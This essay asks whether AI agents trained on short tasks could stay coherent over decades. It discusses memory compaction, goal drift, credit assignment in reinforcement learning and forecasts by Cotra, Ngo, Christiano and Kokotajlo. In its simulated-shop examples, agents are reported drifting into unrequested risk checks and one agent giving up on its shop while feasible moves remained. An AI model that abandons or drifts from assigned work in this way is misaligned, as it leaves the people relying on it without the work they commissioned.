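# Long-term coherence of AI agents over decades: whether it would emerge without being trained or tested for

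## What would it mean for an AI agent to stay coherent for decades?

In research on AI agents, long-term coherence is the ability to pursue one goal throughout a long assignment, following a single plan and revising it as the evidence changes. Developers train and test agents mostly on tasks that last minutes, hours or days. Nobody has observed an agent working for twenty years, and it is an open question whether one that does well over a day would also do well over decades.

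Suppose a charity hands its endowment to an AI agent for twenty years. The instructions, which fit on a page, are to invest the money, pay for scholarships every year, and keep the capital's value ahead of inflation. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It chooses an action (a trade, an email, a database query), sees the result, and chooses again. The harness is the software around the model that runs the loop, supplies the tools, keeps the files, and restarts the work after a crash. It can make a large difference to how well the agent performs. In *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026), eight language models ran a simulated online shop for a year. The same models finished with 53.3% more net assets, on average, under a harness with built-in memory and planning tools than under a bare loop.

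The model can attend to only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Twenty years of statements, letters and trades will not fit. Even a 24-hour run overflows every window on the field's roadmap, according to the practitioner's guide *Long-running Agents* (Osmani, 2026). So the harness has to periodically replace older text with a shorter summary, a step engineers call compaction, and keep whatever else it needs in files.

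Before the charity started using the agent, developers trained the model by having it attempt tasks. An episode is one complete attempt, from start to final score. The training signal is what training uses to change the model, either the score or, in other kinds of training, an example to copy. Managing an endowment for twenty years would be one very long episode, and no developer has ever scored such an episode.

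### What coherence requires

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, defines coherence as consistency between an agent's actions and a single evolving picture of the goal and the plan. The picture has to evolve because a fund manager who never changed a holding in twenty years would be stubborn rather than coherent. Shi and colleagues likewise ask for purposeful behaviour that adapts to accumulated evidence. A coherent agent can still fail, since a fund can follow a sensible plan and lose money in a market crash.

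For the endowment, coherence means having usable memory, a stable goal and the ability to recover from errors. Any one of these can fail without the other two failing.

Staying coherent for decades depends partly on memory. In year three, a donor might give money for nursing students only. The agent writes the condition down, but a later compaction drops it. In year eight the agent pays the nursing money to an engineering student. It is still working towards scholarships and still repairs the mistakes it finds, but nothing left in its files would reveal this one. *YC-Bench* (2026) tests memory under similar conditions by having an agent run a simulated startup for a year while seeing only a scratchpad and the last 20 turns of its history. Agents that do not write down which clients are adversarial repeat costly mistakes once the history drops out of view. Shi and colleagues describe a stranger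 memory failure in an agent running a simulated shop. On Day 282 of 365, it took Day 285 for the end of the run and stopped filling the shop's empty slots. It kept its goal, but it corrected the mistake only after the simulated clock had passed Day 285.

An agent's behaviour can gradually depart from its assigned goal even when its instructions are intact, which researchers call "goal drift". The charity's agent could still quote its instructions word for word, but after two bad years in the markets it spends much more of its time on risk checks. By year nine it inspects the portfolio every morning and has not advertised a scholarship since year seven. Something similar happened when Shi and colleagues ran Qwen3.7-Max, a model from Alibaba, in the bare loop. Supply chain checks rose from 14% to 34% of its remaining tool calls, while it did little sourcing or repricing unprompted. In its quietest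 30 days, it used a tool in only about one in nine decision windows.

The third failure is carrying an error forward, and good records make it worse. In year four the endowment agent adopts a wrong rule about how much the fund can safely pay out. It remembers everything and its goal has not changed, but each annual plan cites the one before, so the error passes into every later year. In the simulated shops, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 inferred that removing weak products would send more customers to the rest. In fact each product drew its own demand, and the shop shrank from 47 listings on Day 54 to three on Day 322. An agent built on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 concluded on Day 104 that its shop could not recover. It then took no action in 355 of the remaining 523 decision windows, although it still had feasible moves.

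Shi and colleagues classify that last case as a lost goal, though it could fit either category. The categories overlap in practice: Osmani describes agents that summarise their original goal and later summarise the summary, losing a little of the goal each time, so that a memory failure ends as goal drift. The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. Better files would have saved the nursing money but would not have helped with the payout rule.

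### Several things that go by the name of "long"

Papers on agents use "long-horizon", "long-context" and "long-term memory" almost interchangeably, but Chen and colleagues distinguish them. They define a task's horizon as the number of successive decisions or actions it takes. They treat context length as a property of the model and memory as a property of the whole system. Memory concerns whether information available at one step or session is still available at a later one.

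Context window size, long-term memory and task length vary independently. The endowment agent could manage with a modest context window if its harness summarised earlier work well enough. A model with an enormous window has no useful long-term memory if every session starts blank. Osmani repeats Anthropic's comparison to a software project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the shift before. An assistant that stores a customer's preferences between two-minute chats has long-term memory but never does a long task. A bigger context window is therefore weak evidence that an agent could stay coherent through a twenty-year job.

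The length of a task is commonly measured in steps, calendar time, or the time a skilled person would need, and these measures can differ by large factors. Suppose the endowment agent reviews the fund four times a year and takes 50 actions at each review. Over twenty years, it would take 4,000 steps. A skilled person who gave the fund one day a week would work about 1,040 days, or some 8,300 hours, over the same period. The calendar time is about 175,000 hours.

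The online shops also show how loosely simulated time tracks the amount an agent does. Each of Shi and colleagues' runs covered 365 simulated days, divided into 8,760 hourly steps, and the agent could act once every 12 steps, or 730 times in all. Over that year, the average number of tool calls ranged from 660 for one model to 7,257 for another, and human participants made 8,311. The simulator included shifting demand and unreliable suppliers, but not the changes that real years bring however few actions the agent takes, such as a new tax law, a bank merger or the withdrawal of the model itself.

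The research organisation METR publishes a "time horizon" for AI, measured by how long tasks take a skilled person. METR (2026) warns against reading this as the length of time an AI can work alone.

An older scheme, from Richard Ngo's *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), also uses human time. It would replace the single threshold of "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) with a sliding scale, on which a *t*-AGI outperforms most human experts at most cognitive tasks when each expert gets time *t* per task. A one-second AGI would have to beat them at recognising objects or judging whether a sentence is grammatical, and a one-minute AGI at looking up facts or answering questions about a short text. At one hour the tasks include exams, short articles and medical diagnoses. At one day they include negotiating a business deal, developing a new app or running a scientific experiment. A one-month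 AGI would carry out medium-term plans coherently (such as founding a startup), supervise large projects and write something as big as an operating system. A one-year AGI would beat humans at "basically everything". Ngo stops there because he thinks longer projects almost always split into parts. In 2023 he rated existing systems as one-second AGIs that were close to reaching one minute and a couple of years away from one hour.

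The *t* limits only the human's time. Ngo confirmed in the discussion under his post that the AI may take any amount of time, so a one-month AGI need never run for a month. The scale measures how hard a task is. It is relevant to coherence because Ngo thought tasks at larger values of *t* were hard due to the need to stay coherent over time. He called this "a very difficult problem, and one humans still struggle at", even though he assumed that evolution selected for it strongly. He added that language models face a further difficulty, because longer episodes take them further from anything in their training data.

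One commenter objected that tasks with the same *t* can be very different. Summarising a 10,000-page book and inventing a new kind of lidar (a laser rangefinder) might each take a person a month, but the inventor spends that month building up concepts that exist nowhere else, which the commenter thought language models could not do without new algorithms. Ngo agreed that AI would not learn to do all one-month tasks at the same time, but expected the gaps to be smaller than one would otherwise guess. The objection seems right as far as it goes, and it applies more strongly to twenty-year tasks, which would include both routine bookkeeping and founding a science.

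How far ahead an agent's goal reaches is also a separate matter. In an essay on the conditions under which AI systems would seek power, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith lists "adequate execution coherence", meaning that the agent carries out its chosen plan instead of dropping it for other priorities. He lists separately a long enough time horizon in what the agent cares about. The endowment agent could run for twenty years without caring about anything beyond the next quarterly report. Carlsmith's examples of jobs that call for a longer view include managing a retirement portfolio, which an agent could work on for ten minutes while weighing outcomes thirty years away.

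### What "emerge" can mean

Whether coherence over decades would emerge without being trained or tested for depends on how strictly we read that condition. The strictest reading rules out all training on long tasks, so twenty-year coherence would have to come from practice on very short ones. That reading no longer fits the field. Chen and colleagues count 167 papers on training for long horizons, and Z.ai advertises its model in the shop experiment as built for long-horizon tasks.

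AI models may already be able to stay coherent for decades. We can't rule this out, because no test has run that long. No training episode has lasted decades either, so a model with this ability would have to have gained it from training on shorter work.

In the case that remains open, developers train on tasks of hours or days and the resulting skill extends to decades. Doing well on tasks longer than any in training is called length generalisation. AI forecasters were already arguing about a milder version of it in 2023. Ngo guessed, very roughly, that *t* would grow tenfold every year and a half, which put coherence over several days six or seven years away. A commenter on his post expected it by the end of 2027, partly because he thought developers could train mostly on short tasks and then fine-tune a little on longer ones. The commenter said several well-known researchers believed instead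 that doing long tasks would take a great deal of training on long tasks. He estimated that training a general AI would take about 10²⁹ operations if he was right and 10³⁶ if they were, and he attributed this ten-million-fold difference to that one disagreement.

They were arguing about days, and decades would be a much larger extrapolation. If a long training episode lasts roughly ten hours, twenty calendar years are about 17,500 times as long, so the skill would have to survive 14 doublings beyond anything the training covered. The gap is smaller in other units. If the ten hours are hours of skilled work, and a human would spend one day a week on the endowment, the factor is about 830, or a little under ten doublings. Counted in steps, an agent has already run for long enough, at least in a test: the quarterly reviews take 4,000 steps, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 7,257 tool calls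 in the bare loop over its simulated year. Which figure matters depends on whether an agent's failures build up with the actions it takes or with the years that pass.

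## Why can developers not simply train agents on tasks that last decades?

The most direct way to get an agent that can run an endowment for twenty years would be to train it on twenty-year endowments, but developers can't do this because each episode would take twenty years. One training environment running without a break completes 8,760 one-hour episodes in a year, and no twenty-year episodes. More computers would allow more episodes to run at once without making any of them finish sooner. A million copies of the environment would complete 8.76 billion one-hour episodes a year, but a twenty-year episode that began in October 2026 would still not be scored until October 2046.

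For shorter tasks, the obstacle is mostly the cost of hardware. *Beyond The Last Horizon*, an essay by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives the example of video games. If each game takes ten hours, a billion games take ten billion hours, which a million machines could finish in about fourteen months. But more hardware can't shorten a single run that has to happen in real time, so one attempt at a task that lasts decades would take decades.

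Even if a developer waited twenty years, a single score at the end would give almost no information about which of the agent's actions were good.

### From a score to a change in the model

In reinforcement learning, the model gives every available action a probability at each step and draws one. When the episode ends, a grader (a person, a program or another model) assigns a score, R. Developers often run the same task several times and subtract the average score, b, so that a run counts as good only if it beat the others. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Actions from good runs become more probable and actions from bad runs less so. In the simplest algorithm of this kind, REINFORCE, the change is

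Δθ = η (R − b) Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here θ is the parameters, and π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability the model gave to the action it took in situation sₜ. The gradient ∇ log π is the direction in which to move the parameters to make that action more probable, and η is a small constant that sets the size of the move. The sum has one term for every action in the run, and each term is multiplied by the same number, R − b.

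Suppose the endowment ends its twenty years with an excellent score. Training then reinforces all 4,000 actions, including both the good sale in year six and the mistake in year eight, when money meant for nursing students went to an engineering student. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which actions contributed to the score. REINFORCE handles it only by averaging over many episodes, since good actions appear more often in good runs than in bad ones.

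The averaging gets slower as runs get longer. If every action adds its own small amount of luck to the final score, the variance of the score grows in proportion to the number of actions. The effect of any single action stays the same size, so the number of episodes needed to detect it grows in proportion too. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, by a researcher at Epoch, an institute that studies trends in AI, cites the same relation from reinforcement learning theory. Managing the endowment for twenty years takes 80 times as many actions as one quarterly review. To learn the same thing about one action, the agent would need 80 times as many episodes, each 80 times as long, or 6,400 times as much experience.

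Disasters make this worse. If an agent had a 50% chance of ruining the fund each year, about one run in a million would last all twenty years. When every run in a batch scores zero, R − b is also zero, and training does not change the model.

Chen and colleagues report that, across the research they survey, a single reward or pass/fail check becomes less informative as tasks get longer. Memory adds a complication, according to work they cite, because the credit for writing a note depends on whichever later step uses it. If the charity's agent records the nursing condition in year three, the note does no good until it stops a wrong payment in year eight.

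One standard way to reduce the noise is to give later rewards less weight. The developer picks a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a reward that arrives k steps after an action is multiplied by γᵏ. With one step a day, twenty years is 7,300 steps. At γ = 0.99, a reward at the end has a weight of about 10⁻³² in the first day's decision, so the fund's final value has no practical influence on what the agent learns to do at the start. A common rule of thumb is that an agent takes into account rewards up to about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, which here is 100 days. Extending this to 7,300 steps requires a γ of about 0.99986, and even then the final reward gets only 37% of its full weight. The developer can also turn off discounting by setting γ to 1, but then none of the noise is removed.

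### Cotra's estimate of what long feedback costs

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI model that could transform the economy. Her estimate depended partly on the model's "effective horizon length", which is how much data the model must process, on average, before one can tell with a given confidence whether a small change to it made it better or worse. She measured this in subjective seconds, meaning seconds of experience at roughly human speed. The horizon is longer when an action's consequences take time to appear, when scores are sparse, when chance affects the results, and when some important situations are rare.

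Her formula was

training compute = F × H × K·Pᵅ

F is the computation the model does per subjective second, H is the effective horizon length, and P is the number of parameters. A model of that size needs K·Pᵅ data points, where K and α come from earlier scaling experiments. Training computation is proportional to H, so if feedback takes a thousand times as long, training takes a thousand times as much computation.

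Cotra thought any value of H from one second to several years was plausible, and called it her biggest source of uncertainty. Her short-horizon case, with a median of 32 seconds, needed about 10³¹ operations. The medium case, at 8.8 hours, needed 3 × 10³⁴, and the long case, at about a year, needed 10³⁸, ten million times as many as the short case. Three years later, the commenter on Ngo's post attributed the same factor to this disagreement.

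The central date of Cotra's forecast, in the 2050s, no longer looks plausible, according to Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* Most of the error came from underestimating algorithmic progress. Cotra expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, and they improved by about 200%. The choice of horizon hardly affected the result, because the high and low cases cancelled out and the middle case alone gives nearly the same date.

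Astral Codex Ten also treats the seconds-long case as refuted because AI systems now do tasks that take people hours. That conclusion seems premature to me, because Cotra's quantity concerns the length of the feedback, not the length of the task.

Models that learned mostly from next-word prediction, where feedback is immediate, can now do tasks of several hours. If anything, this is evidence for short effective horizons.

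Epoch tentatively concluded that nobody can use horizon length to forecast training costs in practice. Someone learning to run a company probably gets much of the useful feedback in far less than months or years, and nobody knows how to divide the job into its faster and slower parts. A naive estimate, which ignores this earlier feedback, makes feedback on running a company up to eight orders of magnitude slower than feedback on balancing a pole on one's hand.

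### Substitutes for a twenty-year episode

If the world around the endowment agent is software, its twenty years of work, about 4,000 actions, can be run in about eleven hours at ten seconds per action. Cotra imagined training in which copies of an agent compete and cooperate through episodes of several subjective years, running much faster than real time. Competition would supply some of the surprises that a simulator lacks. In a small version of the idea, OpenAI had teams of agents play hide-and-seek, and the agents developed strategies and counter-strategies that nobody had taught them.

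Developers can simulate decades, but a simulator written in 2026 contains only the banks, software and tax rules that its programmers thought of in 2026. If an agent's failures build up with the number of actions it takes, training on simulated decades could remove most of them. But if they build up as the outside world changes, the agent would practise taking 4,000 actions and get very little practice with the changes that make twenty years hard.

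Step-level rewards address the credit problem directly by scoring the agent's work along the way. In the reference result, as Chen and colleagues describe it, Lightman and colleagues compared two ways of training a model to grade mathematical solutions. Judging each step worked significantly better than judging only the final answer, but it took 800,000 human labels. No agent developer could pay for that on every task, so newer methods generate the step scores automatically, which risks rewarding steps that only look plausible. Final scores may also assign credit less crudely than the REINFORCE formula suggests, because GRPO, an algorithm that compares each run with others at the same task, does some step-level credit assignment as a side effect.

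For the endowment, the harder problem is that the grader has to know in year three what will matter in year twenty. Cotra compares training on such early judgments to raising children, who brush their teeth for an adult's approval today and get the benefit much later. That works because adults know what happens to people who don't brush, but nobody has yet seen which habits of an AI agent lead to good results after twenty years.

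Developers can also use a curriculum, which starts with short versions of a task and lengthens them as the model improves. Most of the training then happens on short tasks, but the total amount of training needed depends heavily on the share of long ones. Cotra used a simple model in which a fraction q of the data comes from one-second tasks, the same fraction of the remainder from ten-second tasks, and so on up to a billion seconds, or about 32 years. The effective horizon, which is the average task length, is 4.4 years when q is 0.2 and 15 minutes when q is 0.8. The second mixture still has one 32-year example in every two million data points, so a training run with a billion data points would need about 500 of them.

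Skill at short timescales can sometimes make up for weakness at long ones. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota learned with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game lasts about twenty. It beat human players largely through fast combat, even though its strategy over the whole game was mediocre. Short-term skill would help less in managing an endowment, because a fund that pays out too much will fail even if its quarterly accounts are flawless.

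Developers could avoid waiting decades by using written records of long human projects. They could train a model to imitate what experts did at each point, or give it twelve years of a real fund's papers and ask it to manage the thirteenth. They could even score a decision from 2006 against what had happened by 2026, although the model's training data may already include the outcome. Few kinds of work leave records as complete as software's. Minutes and annual reports, for example, mostly omit the options that people considered and dropped. SWE-Bench-CL, a benchmark described by Chen and colleagues, uses software records to test whether an agent improves with experience, by arranging real programming issues in the order they arose in each project.

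### Skills that nobody can practise

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that these substitutes will fail for most skills. His subject is whether automated AI research would quickly lead to superintelligence, but the argument is also relevant to long tasks. AI models get good at what they practise, he says, but for most tasks the practice data do not exist, so learning more from each example would not help. The internet is full of descriptions and advice but has few records of the steps people took. Training on it is like training AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, on chess commentary instead of chess games.

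Reed thinks simulation fails for two reasons. First, without access to the real task, AI researchers in a data centre cannot tell whether their model has improved at it. He notes that human maintainers would reject almost half of the programming solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a widely used coding test. Second, much of the relevant information consists of people's choices in a market, which do not exist until people make them. He concludes that AI systems will have to learn most skills through deployment in the real economy. This limit is even stricter for tasks that last decades, because an agent would need decades to practise one in the real economy.

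The best reply is that working for twenty years may not be a separate skill. AI Futures Project gives the example of Mark Zuckerberg, who built Facebook over two decades by programming a website, raising capital, hiring people and so on, one stage at a time, with at most a vague plan for the whole. On this account, he needed ordinary skills plus some "meta-skills", such as learning new skills and working out which one to use. An agent could practise all of these in short episodes.

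Some evidence for this comes from programming. In the discussion of *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, one commenter attributed the success of AI systems on very long software tasks mainly to how easily the work divides into parts, and less to reinforcement learning on such tasks. But the commenter expected weaker results on work that would be hard to delegate to a large team whose members each knew little about the whole. Reed also argues that a developer can't tell whether a general method of learning on the job is any good without a varied set of real problems to try it on.

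Reed's argument holds better for some parts of coherence than for others. It is probably wrong about keeping usable records, because agents can practise this. A developer can wipe an agent's context every ten minutes, thousands of times a week, and check whether its notes were good enough to continue. The argument seems right about noticing that a payout rule is slightly too generous, because the evidence against the rule may take fifteen years of market returns to arrive.

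### How long training runs are, and what deployment adds

Developers of the leading models publish little about how long their training episodes last, so the evidence is indirect. At a time when METR's data ran to early 2025, AI Futures Project guessed that training was perhaps 90% next-word prediction, 9% simple coding problems or short essays, and 1% everything else. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, described a supply chain of companies that build training environments, for example to teach models to navigate a web browser or write financial models in Excel. Chen and colleagues (July 2026) describe credit assignment as spreading one reward over dozens of actions. These sources don't give an exact length, but a training episode has to end before the developer releases the model, and the leading companies now release new models every few months.

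Patel takes developers' spending on training environments as a sign that they expect their models to keep generalising poorly, since a model that could learn on the job would not need to be trained on each piece of software beforehand. He also gives a counterargument, that teaching a common skill once is cheaper than having every copy of a model learn it separately. The spending is therefore weak evidence about whether skill at short tasks extends to long ones.

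Deployment could eventually supply longer experience than any training run. Patel relays a suggestion from the researcher Beren Millidge that agents might do jobs and then bring what they learned back to a central model, which would train on all of it. He expects diminishing returns, with the first thousand consulting agents learning a great deal and the next thousand less. Adding agents also would not lengthen the experience, since a million agents that start work on the same day would each have only one year of experience a year later.

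The market can also act as a training signal without anyone intending it. Charities renew their contracts with agents that keep the accounts in order and drop the ones that lose documents, and developers build on the models and harnesses that sell. Over time this should favour coherence even if no developer measures it. But the signal is slow. Suppose 50% of one company's agents and 52% of a rival's would manage an endowment well for twenty years. Telling the two apart reliably would take around 10,000 deployments of each and twenty years of waiting, and by then neither product would still be on sale.

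In practice, customers decide after a year or two whether to keep an agent, based on what they have seen. They are likely to drop one that loses a donor's letter. But an agent that pays out slightly too much will fund more scholarships than its competitors for years, and may well win new customers as a result.

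## Why might skill on short tasks extend to decades, and why might it not?

If developers can't train an agent on tasks that last decades, it has to rely on what it learned from shorter ones. Paul Christiano, who researches AI alignment, thinks such learning could carry over. In an online discussion, he imagined a model trained on tasks of up to 100 days and listed ways it might then plan over 10,000 days, or about 27 years.

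Christiano meant the list partly as a warning. When he designs methods for making AI safe, he tries not to rely on this kind of generalisation, because he doesn't expect it to work as reliably as people hope. He still thinks it is a useful guide to what AI systems will do.

Suppose the owners of a hearing-aid firm ask an agent to keep it in business for 27 years, and the agent has practised running firms for up to 100 days at a time.

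### Five ways to get from 100 days to 10,000

The agent could gather money and other flexible resources today and leave the rest of the plan until tomorrow. It can take this same first step with 100 days to go or 10,000, then follow its policy for the remaining 99 or 9,999. Cash, credit and a good name among audiologists help the firm whether the next recession comes in month three or year twenty. But the agent may have trouble with projects that pay off later than anything it has practised. A new sound chip might take three years to develop. If the agent looks only 100 days ahead each morning, the chip always appears as a pure cost, and the firm never starts work on it. To avoid this, the agent would have to count a half-finished chip as a resource, which it would have learned to do only if the score at day 100 included the value of one.

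Christiano next suggests chaining short predictions together. If a model f takes the firm's current state s and predicts its state 100 days ahead, the agent can feed the forecast back in to get f(f(s)), the predicted state after 200 days. After a hundred rounds it has a forecast for year 27. If the model overestimates sales by 1% in every round, that forecast will be about 2.7 times the true figure, since 1.01¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.7. Random errors of 1% partly cancel and leave the forecast off by only about 10%. The agent can also start again each quarter from the real figures, so a bad forecast for year 20 does little harm unless the agent signs a 20-year lease because of it. Christiano adds that the predictor itself must generalise. Here that means predicting well for the markets of year 15 when the only information about them is the model's own earlier forecasts.

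A valid deduction works as well over 10,000 days as over 100. Suppose the firm's main patent expires in year 12, a large loan falls due in year 13, and prices usually collapse when a patent ends. The agent can conclude in year one that the firm needs a second product or a smaller loan, even if it never saw a patent expire in training. But the agent needs the right premises, and in year one nobody may know that ordinary earphones will do the same job as the firm's product by year nine.

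Fourth, the agent may have learned a general method of abstraction. If it can group seconds into minutes, minutes into hours, and so on up to weeks, the same method might group weeks into months and months into years. Christiano compares this to working on a logarithmic scale, where the model has seen 1 to 10 and has to continue with 11, 12 and 13. From one second to 100 days is about seven factors of ten, and 10,000 days adds only two more. Managers do something similar when they turn emails into projects, projects into quarterly targets, and targets into a strategy. The method works less well when a longer period brings new kinds of problems rather than larger versions of earlier ones. For example, every engineer who designed the first hearing aid may retire within the 27 years, and dealing with one engineer's holiday during a quarter does little to prepare the agent for that.

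Finally, Christiano expects that many ways of reasoning, including some that are hard to describe, extend to longer periods, and that others don't. If developers train the model on tasks that last three seconds, then 30 seconds, then five minutes and so on, the ways of reasoning that don't extend will fail at some length, and training will gradually remove them. An agent that keeps every supplier's terms in its context window might do well for a day and fail by day ten, so it would lose the habit. But an agent that never looks for a second supplier could pass at every length up to 100 days, then lose its only supplier in year six. The owners therefore also need to worry about habits that fail only after the longest period used in training.

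### What short episodes leave out

Ngo's main reason for doubt was that longer episodes take a model further from its training data. By day 9,000, the hearing-aid agent would be reading its own files about products that didn't exist when its training ended, and working under laws that nobody had proposed by then. The harness can give each day a familiar format by starting the agent with an empty context window and a page of notes, but it can't do much about the unfamiliar content. So how far the agent gets from its training data may depend more on how much the firm and the world have changed than on how long it has been running.

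*The Scale Problem in AI*, an essay about agents that plan using a learned model of the world, gives a more specific reason. A model trained on episodes of length L may become accurate about what happens within L but stay inaccurate about anything slower. Fifteen-second episodes could teach it how objects collide, but probably not how people organise politically. Some influences are too small to matter within L but can decide the outcome over much longer periods. The model can still extrapolate if everything relevant is visible, but much of what drives people is hidden.

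If the hearing-aid firm loses 3% of its customers each year because younger audiologists prefer another brand, it loses 0.8% over 100 days, which is easy to mistake for an ordinary bad quarter. Over 27 years it loses more than half. Rare events also matter more over decades. A disaster with a 2% chance of happening each year occurs in about one 100-day episode in 180, so an agent that ignores it does almost as well in training. Over 27 years, the chance of the disaster is about 42%.

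These numbers also show a limit to the argument. A developer who trains on thousands of 100-day episodes will have plenty of data to detect an average loss of 0.8%, even though no single episode reveals it. The scale problem is harder to avoid when the cause stays constant throughout an episode, or when the model can't observe any sign of it. The essay's author makes the same distinction in the comments.

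The essay also suggests several ways that skill on short tasks might extend to longer ones. A train journey takes hours, but it consists of many short events of the same kind, so a model that understands the pieces can probably work out the whole. There may also be a feasible training length, perhaps weeks, beyond which people themselves extrapolate without much trouble. And a model can copy human strategies or learn from human writing, in which people have already picked out the factors that matter over long periods. The author thought this was why GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was quite good at questions about long timescales, although agents that learned a world model from their own experience had no comparable way to learn from books.

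One commenter pointed out that even an agent that will run for only 15 minutes would benefit from understanding why people have jobs and families, because that helps it predict what they will do in that time. Another thought an AI that had read centuries of market history would remember past crashes more vividly than any living trader. A longer period can also give an agent more time to recover from mistakes or hire someone else to fix them. A sceptic replied that some of what a chief executive learns from experience will never show up in short episodes, and that many generals studied every earlier war and still made new mistakes.

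Today's agents start from language models, so they have the advantage attributed to GPT-3 in the essay. That makes the scale problem less serious for influences that people have noticed and described. Our firm's agent will know that brands fade and patents expire, but it may still have trouble telling that its own brand is fading.

### Ruthenis's fixed horizon

Thane Ruthenis (2025), in *A Bear Case*, argued that the whole approach has a built-in limit. He thought real agency requires staying on target even after the task has become very complicated to describe using the patterns the agent had memorised at the start. By year ten, the hearing-aid firm has its own odd contracts, product faults and half-kept promises to customers, few of which fit a standard pattern. Ruthenis thought language models had hardly improved at handling such situations since GPT-3.5, the 2022 model behind the first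 ChatGPT, and took longer to fail only because they had memorised more patterns.

In the discussion that followed, he said he would have expected reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, to learn a compact method of reasoning that works for any length of time. Instead, each seemed to have a fixed range, and OpenAI had to scale up from o1 to o3 to extend it. He expected the same for agents. Each slight increase in their horizon would require steeply more training, perhaps exponentially more, and they would never quite learn the general method.

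If Ruthenis means "exponential" literally, training on tasks that last decades is infeasible. For example, if every additional 100 days doubled the cost of training, going from 100 days to 10,000 (about 27 years) would multiply the cost by 2⁹⁹, or about 6 × 10²⁹. But Ruthenis put a question mark after the word and gave no measurements of how cost rises with task length.

One commenter who disagreed with Ruthenis expected training in many varied environments to produce general skill at long tasks. Another suggested dividing long tasks by whether a stranger could take over after a short talk and a look at the previous worker's notes, and expected AI to manage the tasks where this was possible. Ruthenis replied that even when a job can be handed over cleanly, the person doing it may not know which information to keep.

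Something similar already happens inside an agent. Each compaction is like replacing Alice with Bob, who has only the summary she left. An agent can therefore work for decades if its job can be handed over this way thousands of times. The payroll at the hearing-aid firm probably could be, but an engineer's half-formed sense of why customers dislike a certain model might be lost.

### How much long training would it take?

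Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster then working at OpenAI, told Ngo in a 2023 comment that a little training on long tasks would be enough. He said that Cotra, Christiano and Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought it would take a lot.

Later that year, Cotra, Kokotajlo and colleagues discussed the disagreement directly in *AI Timelines*. Kokotajlo described long training as a "cherry on top". As a rough estimate, he thought that if a model learns from 100 trillion examples of predicting the next moment, 100 million or fewer examples of tasks a million seconds long would probably be enough. If each short example lasts a second and, as Cotra assumed, the compute an example needs is proportional to the time it covers, 100 million long tasks would need as much compute as the short examples, since each set totals 10¹⁴ seconds. Adding the long tasks would therefore double the training compute,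 whereas making every example a million seconds long would multiply it by a million.

A million seconds is less than twelve days, so even if Kokotajlo is right about the recipe, the hearing-aid agent would have to work for about 860 times as long as the longest tasks in it.

He described Cotra's 2020 view correctly, since her forecast then gave most of its weight to training on medium and long horizons, but the description was out of date by 2023. In the dialogue she told Kokotajlo that she now agreed with him, and that language models trained on short horizons, plus some tinkering, looked like the default route. She also counted him among the few people whose views in 2020 had been more accurate than hers. They still disagreed about when AI would be able to do 99% of the jobs people then did fully remotely. Kokotajlo's median estimate was four years away and Cotra's was 13. She expected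 that larger models and more tinkering would be needed, partly because models were poor at learning new things from the text in front of them.

Cotra's change of mind gives only limited support to the idea that skill on short tasks extends to decades. In 2020 she thought that learning an unfamiliar skill efficiently, such as a new kind of mathematics, might require long training. By 2022 she had decided that AI could transform the world without this ability, because speeding up AI research would be enough. She had seen little evidence that the ability itself would need less training than she had thought. An agent that runs a hearing-aid firm for 27 years would have to learn new skills many times, so her original worry still applies to it.

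The attribution doesn't fit Christiano well, because his list of routes describes how short training might be enough. Elsewhere he described most long-range planning as short-range thinking about the distant future, though he thought it was a fair question whether forming new concepts or understanding a field deeply needs something longer. Cotra recalled that he gave more weight than she had to language models plus a lot of "decomposition and tinkering", but expected everything to be hard and slow. That slow forecast may have made it look as if he believed long training was needed. Kokotajlo's comment also named Shah, but didn't cite anything he had said.

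In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra later asked the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan a related question, whether better transfer from areas with plenty of data could replace training on the real job. Narayanan had just said that AI could learn to handle unusual cases, but that it would often have to do so inside real organisations, which limits how quickly it can improve. For the hearing-aid firm, this would mean that much of the learning happens after deployment, only as fast as customers and suppliers create problems.

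### How the dated predictions have turned out

*Clarifying and predicting AGI* gave better than even odds that, at the end of 2025, the best humans would still beat AI at "robustly pursuing a plan over multiple days". That prediction appears to have held. Even in the 2026 shop experiment, one agent gave up on its shop and another got the deadline wrong. The word "robustly" is important, though, because by then agents could often complete very large software projects.

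Ngo's rate of progress looks too slow. A horizon that starts at one second in 2023 and grows tenfold every year and a half reaches only about three minutes by October 2026, and models now do many tasks that take people hours. Kokotajlo expected growth to speed up, partly because AI would help with AI research. He tentatively forecast 100 seconds for 2025, 2,000 seconds for 2026 and infinity for 2027. A later commenter thought this forecast was "holding up pretty well", because measured horizons were growing and the growth was plausibly accelerating.

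That supports the shape of Kokotajlo's curve more than its numbers, because he was counting AI systems that could do nearly all intellectual tasks of a given length, and the measurements cover far fewer kinds of work. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the task length at which AI succeeds half the time is around 20 times longer for one class of easily checked software tasks than for METR's selection. The author had expected a factor of about four. On tasks chosen at random from the internal work of AI companies, the length is shorter than on METR's. A single number for a model's "horizon" therefore omits large differences between kinds of task. The dates for Kokotajlo's boldest predictions, including the end of 2027 for robust plans over several days, haven't arrived.

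Ruthenis has a mixed record. In March 2025 he expected the evidence against his view to disappear by the end of the year, and it didn't. He said software agents broke down once a codebase became complex enough, which is hard to reconcile with the massive projects they can now often complete. But he also predicted that reinforcement learning would not extend much beyond work whose results are easy to check, and the large projects are mostly of that kind, unlike running a firm for 27 years.

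### How far ahead is planning worth the trouble?

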